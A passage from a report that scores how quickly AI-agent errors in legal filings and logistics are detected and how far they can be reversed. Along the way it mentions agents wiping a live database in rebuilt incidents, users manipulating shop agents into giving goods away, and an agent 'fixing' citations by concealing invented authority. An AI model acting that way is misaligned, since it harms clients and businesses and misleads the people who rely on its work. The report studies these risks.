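When an agent puts a wrong citation in a court filing, the other side gets a copy, usually has a few weeks to answer, and gains by exposing the mistake. The judge or a clerk then reads both sides' arguments and can look up a citation in minutes. By contrast, colleagues may never check a citation in an internal memo.

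These outside readers matter because many of the lawyers involved have few colleagues to check their work. In *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, Pfefferkorn studied 114 US cases up to October 2025 and found that 90 percent of the firms had 25 lawyers or fewer.

Five US cases give a rough idea of the delay between a party filing a document and someone first challenging it. They are a convenience sample of cases in which court papers show both dates, at least approximately.

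| Case | Filed | First challenged | By | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mata v. Avianca | 1 March 2023 | 15 March 2023 | Opponent | 14 days |
| Wadsworth v. Walmart | 22 January 2025 | 6 February 2025 | Court | 15 days |
| Jakes v. Youngblood | 5 May 2025 | 27 May 2025 | Opponent | 22 days |
| Coomer v. Lindell | 25 February 2025 | 21 April 2025 | Court | 55 days |
| Fletcher v. Experian | About September 2025 | 18 December 2025 | Court | About 3 months |

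The median time to discovery is 22 days. The median for all invented citations is probably higher, because the sample contains only errors that somebody caught, and several of the cases are famous. The sample also leaves out a Texas appeal that might have widened the range. *Fake Case Citations Land Two Attorneys in Hot Water Over AI Misuse* reports that a court questioned four citations in a brief from May 2024, but it doesn't date the court's order.

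Judges can't check everything. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* quotes a Texas judge who said that one of the country's busiest courts had few resources for finding false citations. In Bloomberg Government's *Pro Se Workers’ AI Assists Lead Courts to Warnings, Sanctions*, another judge recalled a brief that at first seemed to make sense but cited cases that didn't exist.

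Opposing lawyers are also a weaker check on errors if they rely on AI themselves. Amir (2026), in *Judge kicks lawyers off cases are finding out both were using AI*, reports on a case in which a judge removed lawyers on both sides who had been using AI.

The other side has a reason not to point out some errors, such as an agent leaving out the client's best defence. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) includes arguments that quietly hurt the client among AI's legal mistakes.

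### When a false citation reaches a ruling

Sometimes nobody notices a fake citation until a judge has relied on it. In the Georgia case Shahid v. Esaam, a trial judge refused to reopen a divorce in an order that cited two non-existent cases. The husband's lawyer had apparently drafted the order. The error was corrected only because the wife appealed. In June 2025, the state's appeals court cancelled the order, sent the case back for a new decision and fined the lawyer $2,500.

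Errors can also start in a judge's office. On 30 June 2025, a federal judge in New Jersey issued an opinion in a shareholder lawsuit against the drug company CorMedix. The opinion contained quotations that didn't appear in the cited cases and misstated the outcomes of some of them. The company's lawyers pointed this out on 22 July, and the judge withdrew the opinion the next day. The judge later said an intern had used ChatGPT. The errors took 22 days to be found, which matches the median for the briefs, probably by coincidence.

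A ruling can mislead people outside the case, since other lawyers may cite it before the court withdraws it. Even when a court only criticises an invented case, its ruling repeats the case's name. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) discusses how legal databases mark such citations.

### What automatic checks miss

A lawyer could have a second agent check each citation before filing. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, June 2026) reports the most detailed test of this.

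The researchers first measured how often the models behind free ChatGPT invent citations. They gave eight models, from late 2023 to late 2025, the same 92 requests for legal documents and checked more than 8,000 citations. The error rate fell from about 25 percent for GPT-3.5 to 1.23 percent for a mid-2024 version of GPT-4o, but was 6.57 percent for GPT-5.1. These rates include only citations that matched no real case or had the wrong case name, not false descriptions of real cases. Newer models also cited more cases per document, often lesser-known ones that were harder to check.

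UNC Law Library cites a 2025 study that found error rates of 17 to 33 percent in legal research tools that look up sources before answering. These rates aren't comparable with the earlier figures because the studies define errors differently.

Liu and colleagues then built a benchmark of 1,300 excerpts. They took 1,000 from appeal briefs filed between 2012 and 2021 and planted errors in half of them. The other 300 were AI-written summaries of what courts had decided, most of them wrong. They gave the models access to a free database of court opinions and tested them on 390 of the excerpts. In the main set-up, GPT-5 could also search the web and had up to 30 steps per excerpt.

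| Planted error | Found by GPT-5 | Found by Claude Code with Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Case that doesn't exist | 100% | 93.5% |
| Name and citation from different cases | 100% | 83.8% |
| Altered quotation | 95.2% | 71.7% |
| False account of what the case says | 83.2% | 66.4% |
| Wrong page number | 52.8% | 3.6% |
| All errors | 84.4% | 62.8% |

Wrong page numbers were the hardest errors to catch, partly because free databases often lack the official ones, but these errors seldom decide a case. False accounts of what a case says are more worrying because a judge could rely on one in a ruling.

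Finding 84.4 percent of errors isn't enough to let an agent file alone. If a brief contains five errors and the checker has an 84.4 percent chance of finding each one independently, it will find all five only about 43 percent of the time. GPT-5 also raised many false alarms, since only 40.8 percent of the passages it flagged were wrong. The newer Opus 4.8, which ran in different software, missed more errors, but 76.1 percent of the passages it flagged were wrong. Liu and colleagues don't test any model newer than Opus 4.8. Later models may well do better, but they would still need access to complete legal databases.

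The perfect score for non-existent cases is probably too optimistic. Liu and colleagues invented these citations using law report series that don't exist, but invented citations in practice usually name a genuine series. To a checker, they may look like genuine cases that the free database lacks. GPT-5 flagged only a quarter of the genuine citations missing from the database. That caution is sensible, but it could also make the model less likely to reject a plausible fake.

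### Correcting or withdrawing a brief

A lawyer who finds an invented citation before the judge rules can usually tell the court and ask to file a corrected brief. Elrod writes that the lawyer in Fletcher should have done this immediately if she had discovered the errors herself. In US federal courts, an opponent who wants sanctions under the main rule on improper filings must first give the filer 21 days to withdraw or correct the document. That grace period doesn't apply if the judge raises the problem.

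The correction has to fix the argument as well as the citation. Vaquill describes an Oregon case, Couvrette v. Wisnovsky, in which lawyers deleted the invented cases but kept the legal claims those cases had supposedly established. The court called this a cover-up, and the penalties and fees reached $110,204. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a lawyer who responded to a warning about false quotations by removing the quotation marks. An agent told to "fix the citations" could easily do something similar.

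Delay in admitting or correcting an error makes the penalty worse. In the New York case LeTennier, the appeal papers contained 23 fake citations, many filed after the lawyer had learned of the problem, according to NYSBA's *Beyond the Mirage*. The sanction was $5,000. The sanction in Fletcher was $2,500, and Elrod says it would probably have been lighter if the lawyer had been more forthcoming.

Some sanctions can't be undone by filing a new brief. Charlotin lists a 2023 Maine case in which the court dismissed a self-represented plaintiff's complaint and ordered them to pay the other side's costs. An appeal may still succeed, but an assessor shouldn't assume it will.

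If the court has already ruled, the losing side in a federal civil case normally has 30 days to appeal. It can also ask the trial judge for relief from the judgment because of a mistake or the other side's misconduct, but the judge can refuse. It must ask within a reasonable time, and no later than a year after the judgment.

### Filings that trigger an order

Some filings take effect before anyone can object. The clearest example is a human error in England, described in the High Court Family Division's judgment in *Williams v Williams* (2024).

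On 3 October 2023, a law firm employee meant to apply for a final divorce order for one client but opened another client's file in the online portal. The employee submitted the application at 5.14 p.m., and the system granted the divorce at 5.35. The firm noticed two days later and applied the next day to have the order set aside. The husband, who learned of the mistake on 11 October, opposed the firm's application. For a short time, a junior judge appeared to have cancelled the divorce, but without a proper hearing.

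In April 2024, after six months of legal work, the High Court refused to undo the divorce. The judge, Sir Andrew McFarlane, accepted that the client had never authorised the application. But the firm had general authority to act for her, and the court had followed the correct procedure. The rule for correcting slips in court orders didn't apply, because the court hadn't made the slip. McFarlane also stressed that everyone must be able to rely on a divorce. If a court could cancel one later, a new marriage might turn out to be void.

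The lasting harm was smaller than it sounds, since the couple had already separated and the wife was seeking a divorce. But they were still disputing money, and the husband was worried about the effect on his will and taxes. An agent that mixed up two case numbers could make the same error. Finding the firm's error faster wouldn't have helped much after the first 21 minutes, but a three-day delay before the order took effect would have given the firm time to stop it.

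US lawyers can also end a case by mistake. Early in a federal lawsuit, a plaintiff can drop it by filing a notice, without a judge's approval. If an agent files the notice in the wrong case, the client can usually sue again, unless the time limit for suing has passed. In Waetzig v. Halliburton (2025), the Supreme Court held that a judge can reopen a case dropped this way. The client can ask for this, but the judge may refuse.

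### Deadlines

Setting a deadline too early does little harm, but if an agent sets one too late, the error can go unnoticed until the real deadline has passed. Suppose a client has until 1 March 2027 to sue, and an agent enters 1 March 2028 in the calendar. Anyone who spots the error before the real deadline can correct it in seconds. The opponent may well know the right date but has no reason to mention it. The firm may find out only when it sues in early 2028 and the opponent objects that the claim is too late.

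People make such errors too. In a footnote, Elrod says the original lawsuit in Fletcher came too late, at least against Experian. The law allowed two years from discovery of the problem. The client had disputed the account with Experian in January and August 2021 but didn't sue until January 2024.

Courts are more forgiving about deadlines within a case, and a federal judge can often accept a late document if the lawyer has a good excuse. Appeal deadlines are stricter, because a party that misses the 30-day deadline to appeal a civil case generally has only another 30 days to ask for more time.

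Even a judge's mistake may not excuse a late appeal. In Bowles v. Russell (2007), a judge gave a prisoner 17 days to appeal when the rules allowed only 14. The prisoner appealed within the 17 days but after the 14, and the Supreme Court held that the appeal was too late. That same year, it held in Lawrence v. Florida that a lawyer's miscalculation wasn't enough to extend a prisoner's filing deadline.

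The client may be able to sue the lawyer for the value of a lost claim, but usually has to prove that the claim would have succeeded. Even a successful suit only brings compensation, which can't replace a lost chance to challenge a conviction.

### Confidential material

An agent that sends documents to the opponent might include a private letter between the client and the lawyer. Such letters are normally privileged, which means the opponent can't demand them or use them as evidence. The opponent's lawyer may be the first to notice, and professional rules in most US states require a lawyer who recognises the mistake to tell the sender promptly.

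In federal cases, the sender can then demand the document back. The recipient must return, destroy or set aside every copy and may not use it until the court settles any dispute. The sender keeps the privilege if it took reasonable care beforehand and acted promptly afterwards. It isn't clear whether letting an agent choose the documents without a check would count as reasonable care. The parties can avoid that question by asking the judge at the start for an order that accidental disclosure won't waive privilege.

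Some states set a fixed period for claiming privilege over material sent by mistake. In Texas, the sender has ten days after discovering the mistake. In 2022, lawyers for the broadcaster Alex Jones accidentally sent the other side a copy of his phone's contents and didn't properly claim privilege in time. The opposing lawyer then used messages from the phone to question Jones in front of the jury.

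If an agent mistakenly sends the other side a letter stating that the client would settle for $200,000, the other side can return the letter but will still know the figure and is unlikely to offer more. If the agent files the letter on a public docket, the court can seal it, but reporters and online archives may already have copies.

Putting the material into a chatbot may cause a problem even if no one accidentally sends it to the opponent. i24NEWS's *Courtroom 'hallucinations'* (2026) reports that a federal court in New York ruled that conversations with chatbots aren't privileged. It would be risky to assume that the ruling covers all of a law firm's tools or none of them.

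### Scores for legal filing

The windows apply to US federal courts unless the table names another place. Detection times for citations come from the five cases above, and the other detection times are estimates.

| Action type | Usual detection route and time | Reversal window | Residue | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief that cites a non-existent case | Opponent or judge, after two weeks to three months | Usually until the court rules; then 30 days to appeal, or up to a year to ask for relief | Wasted time, sanctions and sometimes a lost case | Medium for detection, high for the window |
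| Brief that misdescribes a real case | Opponent or judge who reads the cited case, after weeks, or nobody | The same, but often closed before anyone notices | Possibly a wrong ruling | Low for detection, high for the window |
| Filing that triggers an order | The filer or the other party, within days | None for a properly issued final divorce order in England; up to a year to ask for relief from a US federal judgment | Changed legal status, or a case that has to start again | High for the English divorce, medium for others |
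| Missed deadline within a case | Court or opponent, within days to weeks | As long as the judge will accept an excuse | Delay, costs and sometimes a lost argument | Medium |
| Missed deadline to sue or appeal | Opponent's objection, often after months | Until the deadline; for civil appeals, generally another 30 days to ask for more time | Usually the whole claim or appeal, less any compensation from the lawyer | High for the window, low for detection |
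| Privileged document sent to the opponent | Either side's lawyer, within days to weeks | As long as the sender acts promptly; ten days from discovery in Texas | Whatever the opponent has learned | High for the rules, low for detection |
| Confidential document on a public docket | Client, opponent or reporter, within hours to months | Until somebody reads or copies it | The disclosure itself | Low |

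## Scoring logistics

Most logistics errors become harder to undo in steps, as people pick, load and move the goods. For the first few hours, an agent's mistake may exist only in a record, which someone can correct for free. A day later the goods may be on a truck, and a week later in another company's warehouse. Customs entries are an exception, because the right goods can arrive on time while the error stays in the paperwork for years.

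### From an order to a delivery

Suppose an agent orders 900 chairs instead of 90. Under US sales law, the buyer can generally withdraw the order until the supplier accepts it, which the supplier may do by confirming the order or shipping the chairs. After that, the buyer needs the supplier's consent or a cancellation clause. If the order is cancelled after warehouse staff have picked the chairs, somebody has to put them back. If the chairs are already on a truck, the carrier has to find and unload them, or bring them back if the truck has left.

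After delivery, the buyer can reject goods that don't match the order, but these chairs do match it. Unless the supplier accepts returns, the buyer has to store or resell 810 chairs.

It isn't always clear when an order becomes binding. Foley & Lardner's *Global Supply Chain Rebound Brings Brand Manufacturer Disputes in 2026* (2026) reports that courts are looking closely at whether placeholder purchase orders and email exchanges commit the parties. One dispute, over plush toys for Walmart, reached a federal appeals court in 2025. An agent that sends a purchase order just to reserve a supplier's capacity could commit its company by accident. An assessor should take the window from the supplier's written terms and, if those terms don't specify one, treat it as closed once the supplier accepts.

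### What it costs to turn a shipment around

Carriers publish what they charge for changes. The example below applies ABF Freight's *ABF 111-AU* (2026), the rulebook of a large US carrier, to a 2,000-pound shipment. It assumes an ordinary freight charge of $600 each way and leaves out fuel surcharges and negotiated discounts.

| When the company notices the error | Extra cost of sending the goods to a nearby address instead | Total cost of getting the goods back |
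|---|---|---|
| Before the carrier sends a driver | None | None |
| When the driver has arrived | Correcting the paperwork | $50.75 for the wasted trip |
| At the carrier's first terminal, before loading | $240 | $465, with collection from the terminal |
| Loaded for the destination terminal, or waiting there | $240 | $1,325 |
| On the delivery truck | $465 | $1,325 |
| After delivery | A new shipment, if the recipient agrees | At least $1,200, if the recipient agrees |

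Changing the shipment before the carrier loads it costs $240, made up of $115 for the change and $125 for relabelling. Once the goods are loaded, getting them back costs $1,325, which covers the journey out, the journey back and the relabelling. Delivery adds little to the carrier's bill, but after it the company depends on the recipient to return the goods.

Rerouting at these prices also depends on whether the carrier can make the change. ABF Freight promises a diligent effort and accepts no responsibility if it fails. XPO's *Tariff CNWY 199-AK.2* (2026) has the same condition, and unlike ABF, XPO won't redirect part of a shipment. An assessor should therefore treat rerouting as likely but not guaranteed.

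If the agent enters the wrong address and nobody there accepts the goods, the cost depends on how long the company takes to respond. ABF charges $360 for another delivery attempt at this weight and $145 a day for storage. XPO charges $370 for the attempt and about $673 for five chargeable days of storage, which would cost $725 at ABF. If ABF gets no instructions within ten days of notifying the parties, it may sell the goods or send them to a landfill.

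A wrong booking can also get more expensive each day. When a customer orders a whole trailer and doesn't use it, ABF Freight charges $290.63 a day from the trailer's arrival until someone says it isn't needed. A mistake that goes unnoticed for three days costs $871.89.

Some delivery instructions are risky even when the address is right. If the shipper writes "Deliver without receipt from consignee" on the paperwork, ABF may leave the goods at the roadside and accepts no liability for them afterwards. An agent that adds this phrase to avoid a failed delivery gives up the signature that would show who took the goods.

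### Agents at freight companies

The largest reported deployment is at C.H. Robinson, a US company that arranges freight for other businesses. The figures are the company's own. In 2025, it said its agents had performed more than 3 million tasks, including price quotes, orders, appointments and tracking. Transport Topics' *C.H. Robinson Expands AI Agents Across Shipment Life Cycle* quotes an executive who said the agents had handled over 1 million quotes and 1 million orders. By March 2026, the company had gone from about 30 agents to "hundreds" (C.H. Robinson, 2026).

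C.H. Robinson uses AI agents to look for other people's errors. When a carrier fails to collect a small shipment, the agents find out why and decide how to keep the goods moving. Air Freight News' *C.H. Robinson launches AI agents to combat industrywide problem* (2026), which repeats the company's announcement, reports that the agents handle 95 percent of checks on missed pickups and that unnecessary return trips have fallen by 42 percent. If this is right, agents in freight can speed up the detection of errors as well as cause them.

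In June 2025, C.H. Robinson announced an agent that chooses the freight classification code, which helps carriers set the price of a shipment. A wrong freight code is easier to find than a wrong customs code, because the carrier handles the goods and loses money if the customer pays too little.

S&P Global (2025) reports similar work at other companies. Two large logistics providers, project44 and FourKites, have built sets of agents, the software company WiseTech was building some for customs and tracking, and the shipping line Maersk launched an AI customs tool in June 2025. None of these accounts gives an error rate. An error rate of one in 1,000 across C.H. Robinson's 3 million tasks would mean 3,000 errors, and the company's announcements wouldn't show them.

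### Shops that agents run

Reports on small experimental shops describe errors much better. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes an office shop run by a version of Claude with the company Andon Labs. The agent lost money in the first phase, partly by selling tungsten cubes far below cost, and Anthropic concluded that the agent made too many mistakes to run the shop successfully.

In the second phase, Anthropic used newer models, let the agent always see what it had paid for each item, and made it check prices and delivery times before answering a request. Weeks with a loss largely disappeared. A second agent, acting as chief executive, was less useful. Discounts fell by about 80 percent after it arrived, but it approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them, and it tripled the number of refunds. It used the same underlying model as the first agent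 and had many of the same blind spots, which is a reason to doubt that one agent can catch another's pricing errors.

The shop can't show how well an agent buys stock on its own, because Anthropic gave the agent no way to pay and it had to check with a person before each purchase. OECD's *AI-Run Vending Machines Suffer Financial Losses and Manipulation in Real-World Trials* (2025) reports losses of over $1,000 in offices and newsrooms, but many of these don't count as agent errors because users tricked the agent into giving goods away.

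Andon Labs' café in Stockholm is closer to an ordinary business. Mona, an agent that uses Google's Gemini, started ordering the café's supplies in April 2026. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* reports that Mona missed its main wholesaler's deadline five times and had to place expensive emergency orders. It also placed ten orders with one supplier in 48 hours, which wasted $106 in delivery fees.

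Other orders made no sense for the café. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes Andon Labs as saying that Mona bought 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove, and 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes to replace fresh ones in sandwiches. Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* adds 6,000 napkins and 3,000 rubber gloves. An Andon Labs employee blamed the model's limited context window, the amount of text it can take into account at once. Once an old order drops out of that window, the agent has no record of placing it. If this is the cause, requiring the agent to read a list of open orders before buying would probably prevent many of the duplicates.

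The baristas noticed these errors when the boxes arrived, or when they had no bread for sandwiches. A large warehouse might take much longer to notice 3,000 extra gloves.

The café's finances are weaker evidence of how well its agent ordered, because too few customers would ruin a café even if its agent ordered perfectly. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that by mid-May the café had spent over $16,000 of its $21,000 budget and sold $5,700 worth of goods. Part of that spending went on setting up. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that by November the café had fewer than ten purchases on most days. On many days, running the model cost at least as much as customers spent.

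Andon Labs also has a shop in San Francisco. In Andon Market's post *On Running a Real Business*, the agent in charge writes that it makes most decisions on orders, prices and staff schedules without human input. This is weak evidence because it comes from the system under test, and the post doesn't count the agent's mistakes.

### Errors that spread through stock levels

An ordering error can do more harm when goods take a long time to arrive. Suppose an agent orders 100 units too many every week from a factory with an eight-week delivery time, and staff notice the problem when the first delivery arrives. By then the agent has placed eight orders, with 800 unwanted units among them. The company may be able to cancel the latest orders, but the factory has probably finished the earlier ones.

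Nike had a similar problem without an AI agent. In June 2000, it began using software from i2 Technologies to forecast demand and plan production. CIO magazine reported in 2004 that the software ordered thousands too many Air Garnett shoes and thousands too few Air Jordans. The software also deleted order data after six to eight weeks, so planners couldn't look up what they had asked each factory to make. Mona's duplicate orders may have had a similar cause.

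Nike had largely fixed the software by about November, but the effects lasted months longer because the wrong shoes were already in production or on their way to shops. In February 2001, the company announced that it would miss its quarterly sales target by about $100 million, and its shares fell by roughly a fifth. i2 blamed the way Nike had introduced the software.

Nike could sell the extra shoes at a discount, but it couldn't recover the sales it lost when customers bought something else. It reportedly flew in some replacements at $4 to $8 a pair, compared with about 75 cents by sea. Ordering too little therefore needs to be scored separately from ordering too much. A shortage may also take longer to find, because sales software doesn't record customers who leave without buying anything.

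### Customs entries

An importer has to give each product a tariff code, which determines the duty. US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) usually releases the goods first and settles the final amount later, in a step called liquidation. Willson International's *Liquidation Overview* (2025) says this generally happens within 314 days of import.

Before liquidation, the importer can file a post-summary correction. A CBP notice in the Federal Register (2026) sets the deadline at 300 days after entry or 15 days before the scheduled liquidation, whichever comes first. With liquidation scheduled for day 314, the importer has until day 299 to file. After liquidation, the importer has 180 days to file a protest, according to CBP, so the deadline in this example is day 494. A protest is also the way to challenge clerical errors and mistakes of fact, according to the Federal Register (2011).

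These dates can shift substantially. FindLaw describes a dispute in which CBP did not liquidate some 2016 imports until late 2018 because the government was still reviewing the duty on them. Since 5 August 2026, CBP's rules have expressly allowed corrections after day 300 when such a review suspends liquidation.

A correction replaces the whole entry, but under the Federal Register notice, it can't change the importer, the date of entry or the port. If a correction raises the duty, the importer has to pay the increase before filing another, so an agent that files a wrong correction could delay the right one.

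The broker USA Customs Clearance notes that an importer who misses the correction deadline has to use a protest or a prior disclosure, in which the importer reports its own violation to reduce the penalty. A disclosure helps importers who paid too little, but it doesn't get money back for those who paid too much.

Suppose an agent picks the wrong tariff code for 200 shipments, spread evenly over two years, and this changes the duty on each by $1,000. An audit then finds the error.

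- If the importer paid too much, it can still correct or protest about 135 of the entries, from the last 494 days. It loses the other $65,000.
- If it paid too little, it may owe the full $200,000, plus interest and possibly penalties. The government generally has five years to bring a penalty case for negligence, and longer for fraud.

An error like this can easily last until an audit, because nobody who handles the shipment has a reason to question the code. The buyer gets the right goods, the duty matches the code, and the payment matches the company's books. An entry can also liquidate without anyone checking the code. If CBP doesn't act within the legal time limit, normally a year, the entry becomes final with the importer's own figures ("deemed liquidation").

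CBP does find some errors earlier. Its *Modification of Timeframes to Reject Entry Summaries* (2018) gave the agency up to 300 days, with a supervisor's approval, to reject entries subject to certain special duties. An AI agent that files ten entries a day could still repeat a mistake on 3,000 of them in that time.

### Dangerous and temperature-sensitive goods

A wrong declaration can lead carriers to handle a load dangerously, and the first sign of the error may be a leak or a fire. In May 1996, a maintenance contractor put old oxygen generators on ValuJet Flight 592 with paperwork that described them as empty canisters. The generators could still produce heat and oxygen, and the resulting fire brought the plane down about ten minutes after take-off, killing all 110 people on board.

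That was a human error, but an agent could copy the wrong description from an old order just as easily. Carriers rely heavily on the shipper for this information. XPO's standard terms, for example, have the shipper declare that it has described and labelled the contents fully and accurately. The error can be corrected safely only until someone first handles or loads the package as if it were harmless, although a warning may still help during the journey.

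An AI agent can ruin a load of temperature-sensitive goods by leaving something out. ABF Freight charges $105 to protect a 2,000-pound shipment from freezing, and the shipper must arrange the service with the terminal in advance and note it on the paperwork. If the agent omits the note, ABF provides no protection and accepts no liability for freezing.

Correcting another error can also remove the protection, because ABF doesn't accept liability for freezing if the customer reroutes the shipment. An agent that pays $240 to correct a wrong address in January may save the delivery but leave the customer to bear the loss if the goods freeze.

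The recipient may find temperature damage on arrival if a temperature recorder travelled with the goods. Without one, food or medicine that got too warm for a few hours can look normal, and people may use it before anyone notices.

### Missing data

No public source appears to report how often freight agents choose a wrong address or tariff code, or how long such errors last. A wrong address belongs in R2 while the carrier can still reroute the goods at a known price, and may reach R4 if a stranger has used the goods. Without detection times, an assessor can't tell which class is typical, so the score should be a range, as with other missing data.

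A company can narrow the range with its own records of changed orders, refused deliveries and customs corrections. If it corrected 70 of its last 100 known address errors before pickup, most such errors are probably cheap to fix. But those records won't include errors where the recipient kept the goods and didn't report it, so the true share corrected before pickup may be lower.

### Scores for logistics

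The customs periods apply to the United States, and the freight charges come from ABF's published prices. Detection times are estimates, and those for stock orders also draw on the experimental shops.

| Action type | Usual detection route and time | Reversal window | Residue | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock order for too much or the wrong item | Staff, when the goods arrive, after days to months | Until the supplier accepts; then its cancellation or return terms | Freight, fees, and unsold or spoiled stock | Medium for small shops, low for large warehouses |
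| Stock order that is too small or too late | Empty shelves, after days to months | Until the supplier's deadline; then only emergency orders | Lost sales and rush delivery | Low |
| Freight booking or dispatch | Driver or warehouse staff, on the day of pickup | Until the carrier sends a driver | $50.75 for a small pickup, or $290.63 a day for an unused trailer, plus delay | High for charges, low for detection |
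| Delivery instruction | Recipient or expected recipient, within days | Free until pickup; then at a price until delivery, if the carrier can make the change | From $240 to two freight charges or more in the example; possibly the goods | High for charges, low for detection |
| Customs entry with too much duty | The importer's own review, after months, or nobody | Usually about 299 days to correct; then a protest within 180 days of liquidation | The overpaid duty, once the protest period ends | High for the rules, low for detection |
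| Customs entry with too little duty | CBP query or audit, after months to years | The same for corrections; prior disclosure may still reduce penalties later | Interest, penalties and staff time | High for the rules, low for detection |
| Declaration of dangerous goods | Carrier's inspection within days, or a leak or fire | Until someone handles or loads the goods unsafely | From a delay to deaths | Low |
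| Declaration of temperature-sensitive goods | Temperature record or recipient, within days; without a record, possibly nobody | Until the goods freeze or get too warm, sometimes within hours | The whole load, and illness if people use it | High for ABF's terms, low for detection |

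## Combining the scores into a ranking

The five sector tables contain 42 action types, each with a detection time, a reversal window and a residue. Comparing them requires a single quantity, and the natural one is exposure, the expected loss from an action type given how often agents perform it, how often they get it wrong, and how much of the harm people can still undo when they discover the error.

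### A formula for exposure

The following formula is this report's own, and nobody has tested it against real losses:

**expected daily loss = n × p × [P(D ≤ W) × (c + uV) + P(D > W) × V]**

- n is the number of actions per day, and p is the share that go wrong.
- V is the value harmed, meaning the loss if nobody ever reverses the error.
- D is the detection latency, including the time needed to start a reversal, and W is the reversal window.
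- c is the cost of a reversal.
- u is the residue share, the part of V that remains even after a reversal in time.

The part in square brackets is the average cost of one error. An error found in time costs c + uV, and one found too late costs V.

Suppose an agent makes one error a day, and each error causes a $10,000 loss unless it is found in time to reverse. A reversal costs $200 and undoes all the harm. If 5 percent of errors are found too late, the expected loss is $690 a day. If 60 percent are found too late, the expected loss is $6,080 a day, although the agent is just as accurate. In the second case, halving the error rate would save $3,040 a day, while reducing the share of errors found too late to 5 percent would save $5,390.

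Faster detection reduces losses much less when reversing an error leaves most of the harm in place. If the agent sends confidential documents and recalling them undoes only a tenth of the harm, u is 0.9. The daily loss is then $9,240 when 5 percent of errors are found late and $9,680 when 60 percent are.

The closest published formula seems to be the one in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026), which adapts the way banks calculate expected credit losses. It multiplies the probability of a harmful action by its severity and its "blast radius", or how much the action can reach. Severity falls as recoverability rises. Recoverability is the chance of detecting the action in time multiplied by the chance of then remedying it. If reversals cost nothing, the bracket above reduces to the same thing, with 1 − u in place of the chance of a remedy. The version here adds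 the cost of reversal and makes the window explicit.

Srivastava (2026) uses a similar breakdown in *R-BED* and warns that it isn't a validated forecast, because each factor needs its own evidence. The error rate p is the hardest factor to obtain. A company has to measure it in its own logs, because incident registries like that of Kumar and colleagues don't count successful actions.

### When one fault repeats

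The average can be misleading when errors come in clusters. Suppose that instead of making one error a day, the agent develops one fault every 100 days, which causes 100 errors at once. Staff find 95 percent of these faults in time and spend $20,000 correcting each. The other 5 percent cost $1 million each. The expected loss is still $690 a day, but a company that budgets $690 a day may not survive the first late discovery. Srivastava therefore keeps expected loss separate from the loss under stress and the loss in the rare worst cases.

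If a fault keeps causing errors until someone stops it, late detection also raises the average, because more errors occur and the older ones become permanent. With k errors a day, the loss from one fault is k × W × (c + uV) + k × (D − W) × V when D is longer than W. For example, a fault might cause ten errors a day, each reversible for two days, with the same costs as before. If someone stops it after two days, all 20 errors are reversible and the loss is $4,000. If it takes five days, 30 of the 50 errors are permanent and the loss is $304,000, which is 76 times as large.

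Agents whose actions are each acceptable can also exceed a company's risk limit together. *The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi, 2026) simulates 50 purchasing agents that can each place orders of up to $50,000 for a company with a daily exposure limit of $250,000. When a price alert prompts them all to buy, every order passes its own check, but the company's exposure averages 2.4 times its limit. With ten agents, exposure stays within the limit, and with 1,000 it reaches 48 times the limit.

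The simulation also tests a circuit breaker that stops all purchases once the observed loss reaches the limit. If loss data arrives instantly, exposure ends at 1.03 times the limit. If the data is delayed by as long as the burst of buying lasts, exposure ends at 2.2 times the limit, which is hardly better than having no breaker. The parameters are invented, so the direction of these results matters more than their size.

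Some evidence suggests that real agents share faults in this way. In *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) rebuilt 96 reported incidents as offline tests and ran agents based on five current models from four companies. The agents repeated the reported mistake in 18 to 33 percent of runs, depending on the model, compared with at most 1 percent when the researchers removed the hazard reported as the cause. In the rebuilt Replit case, where the tests ran on the live database, the agents wiped the data in about half of the runs. Of the 72 incidents with real-world harm, 62 had no attacker.

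These percentages suggest that a company can't make its agents' errors independent just by buying from several vendors. If the company's test scripts point at the live database, any of those agents may run them. Every test contained a known hazard, so the percentages aren't error rates for ordinary work.

### Why multiplying ratings goes wrong

Companies often lack the probabilities and dollar amounts that the formula needs, so many use ratings instead. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), engineers list the ways a product or process can fail and rate each from 1 to 10 for severity, occurrence and difficulty of detection. They multiply the three ratings to get a risk priority number between 1 and 1,000.

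Wheeler (2011), in *Problems With Risk Priority Numbers*, objects that such ratings give only an order. A severity of 8 is worse than a 4, but not necessarily twice as bad, so multiplying the ratings gives a meaningless number. The 1,000 possible combinations also share only 120 values, so very different failures can tie. Quality Digest (2020) compares a failure rated 10 for severity, 8 for occurrence and 3 for detection with one rated 3, 8 and 10. Both score 240, but the first can kill a customer and the second is a minor annoyance.

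Multiplying ratings into a risk priority number can mislead even when the ratings have percentages attached. Radiotherapy still uses the method, for example in the *PTCOG Treatment Efficiency Subcommittee Risk Assessment Report on Patient-Specific Quality Assurance* (2026). On its scales, raising the occurrence rating from 1 to 2 means a failure is twice as frequent, while raising the detection rating from 1 to 2 means it is 20 times as likely to go undetected. Either change doubles the risk priority number.

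Detection in FMEA usually means catching a fault before the product reaches the customer. The number also leaves out how long a fault lasts after that and whether anyone can still reverse it, because FMEA rates neither. Both are essential for ranking agent errors, and they are the only differences between the $690 and $6,080 cases.

The car industry, where the method is widely used, has moved away from multiplying the ratings. An earlier version of SAE International's standard had already played down a threshold score as the main reason to act. In a joint handbook with its German counterpart, the US industry group AIAG (2019) replaced the risk priority number with "action priority" tables, and SAE International (2021) adopted the same approach in its standard. Engineers look up the combination of three ratings to get a high, medium or low priority. Severity has the most weight and detection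 the least. In a Quality Digest example, a drilling process with ratings of 7, 8 and 8 has high priority, and this doesn't change when an automatic check improves the detection rating to 2.

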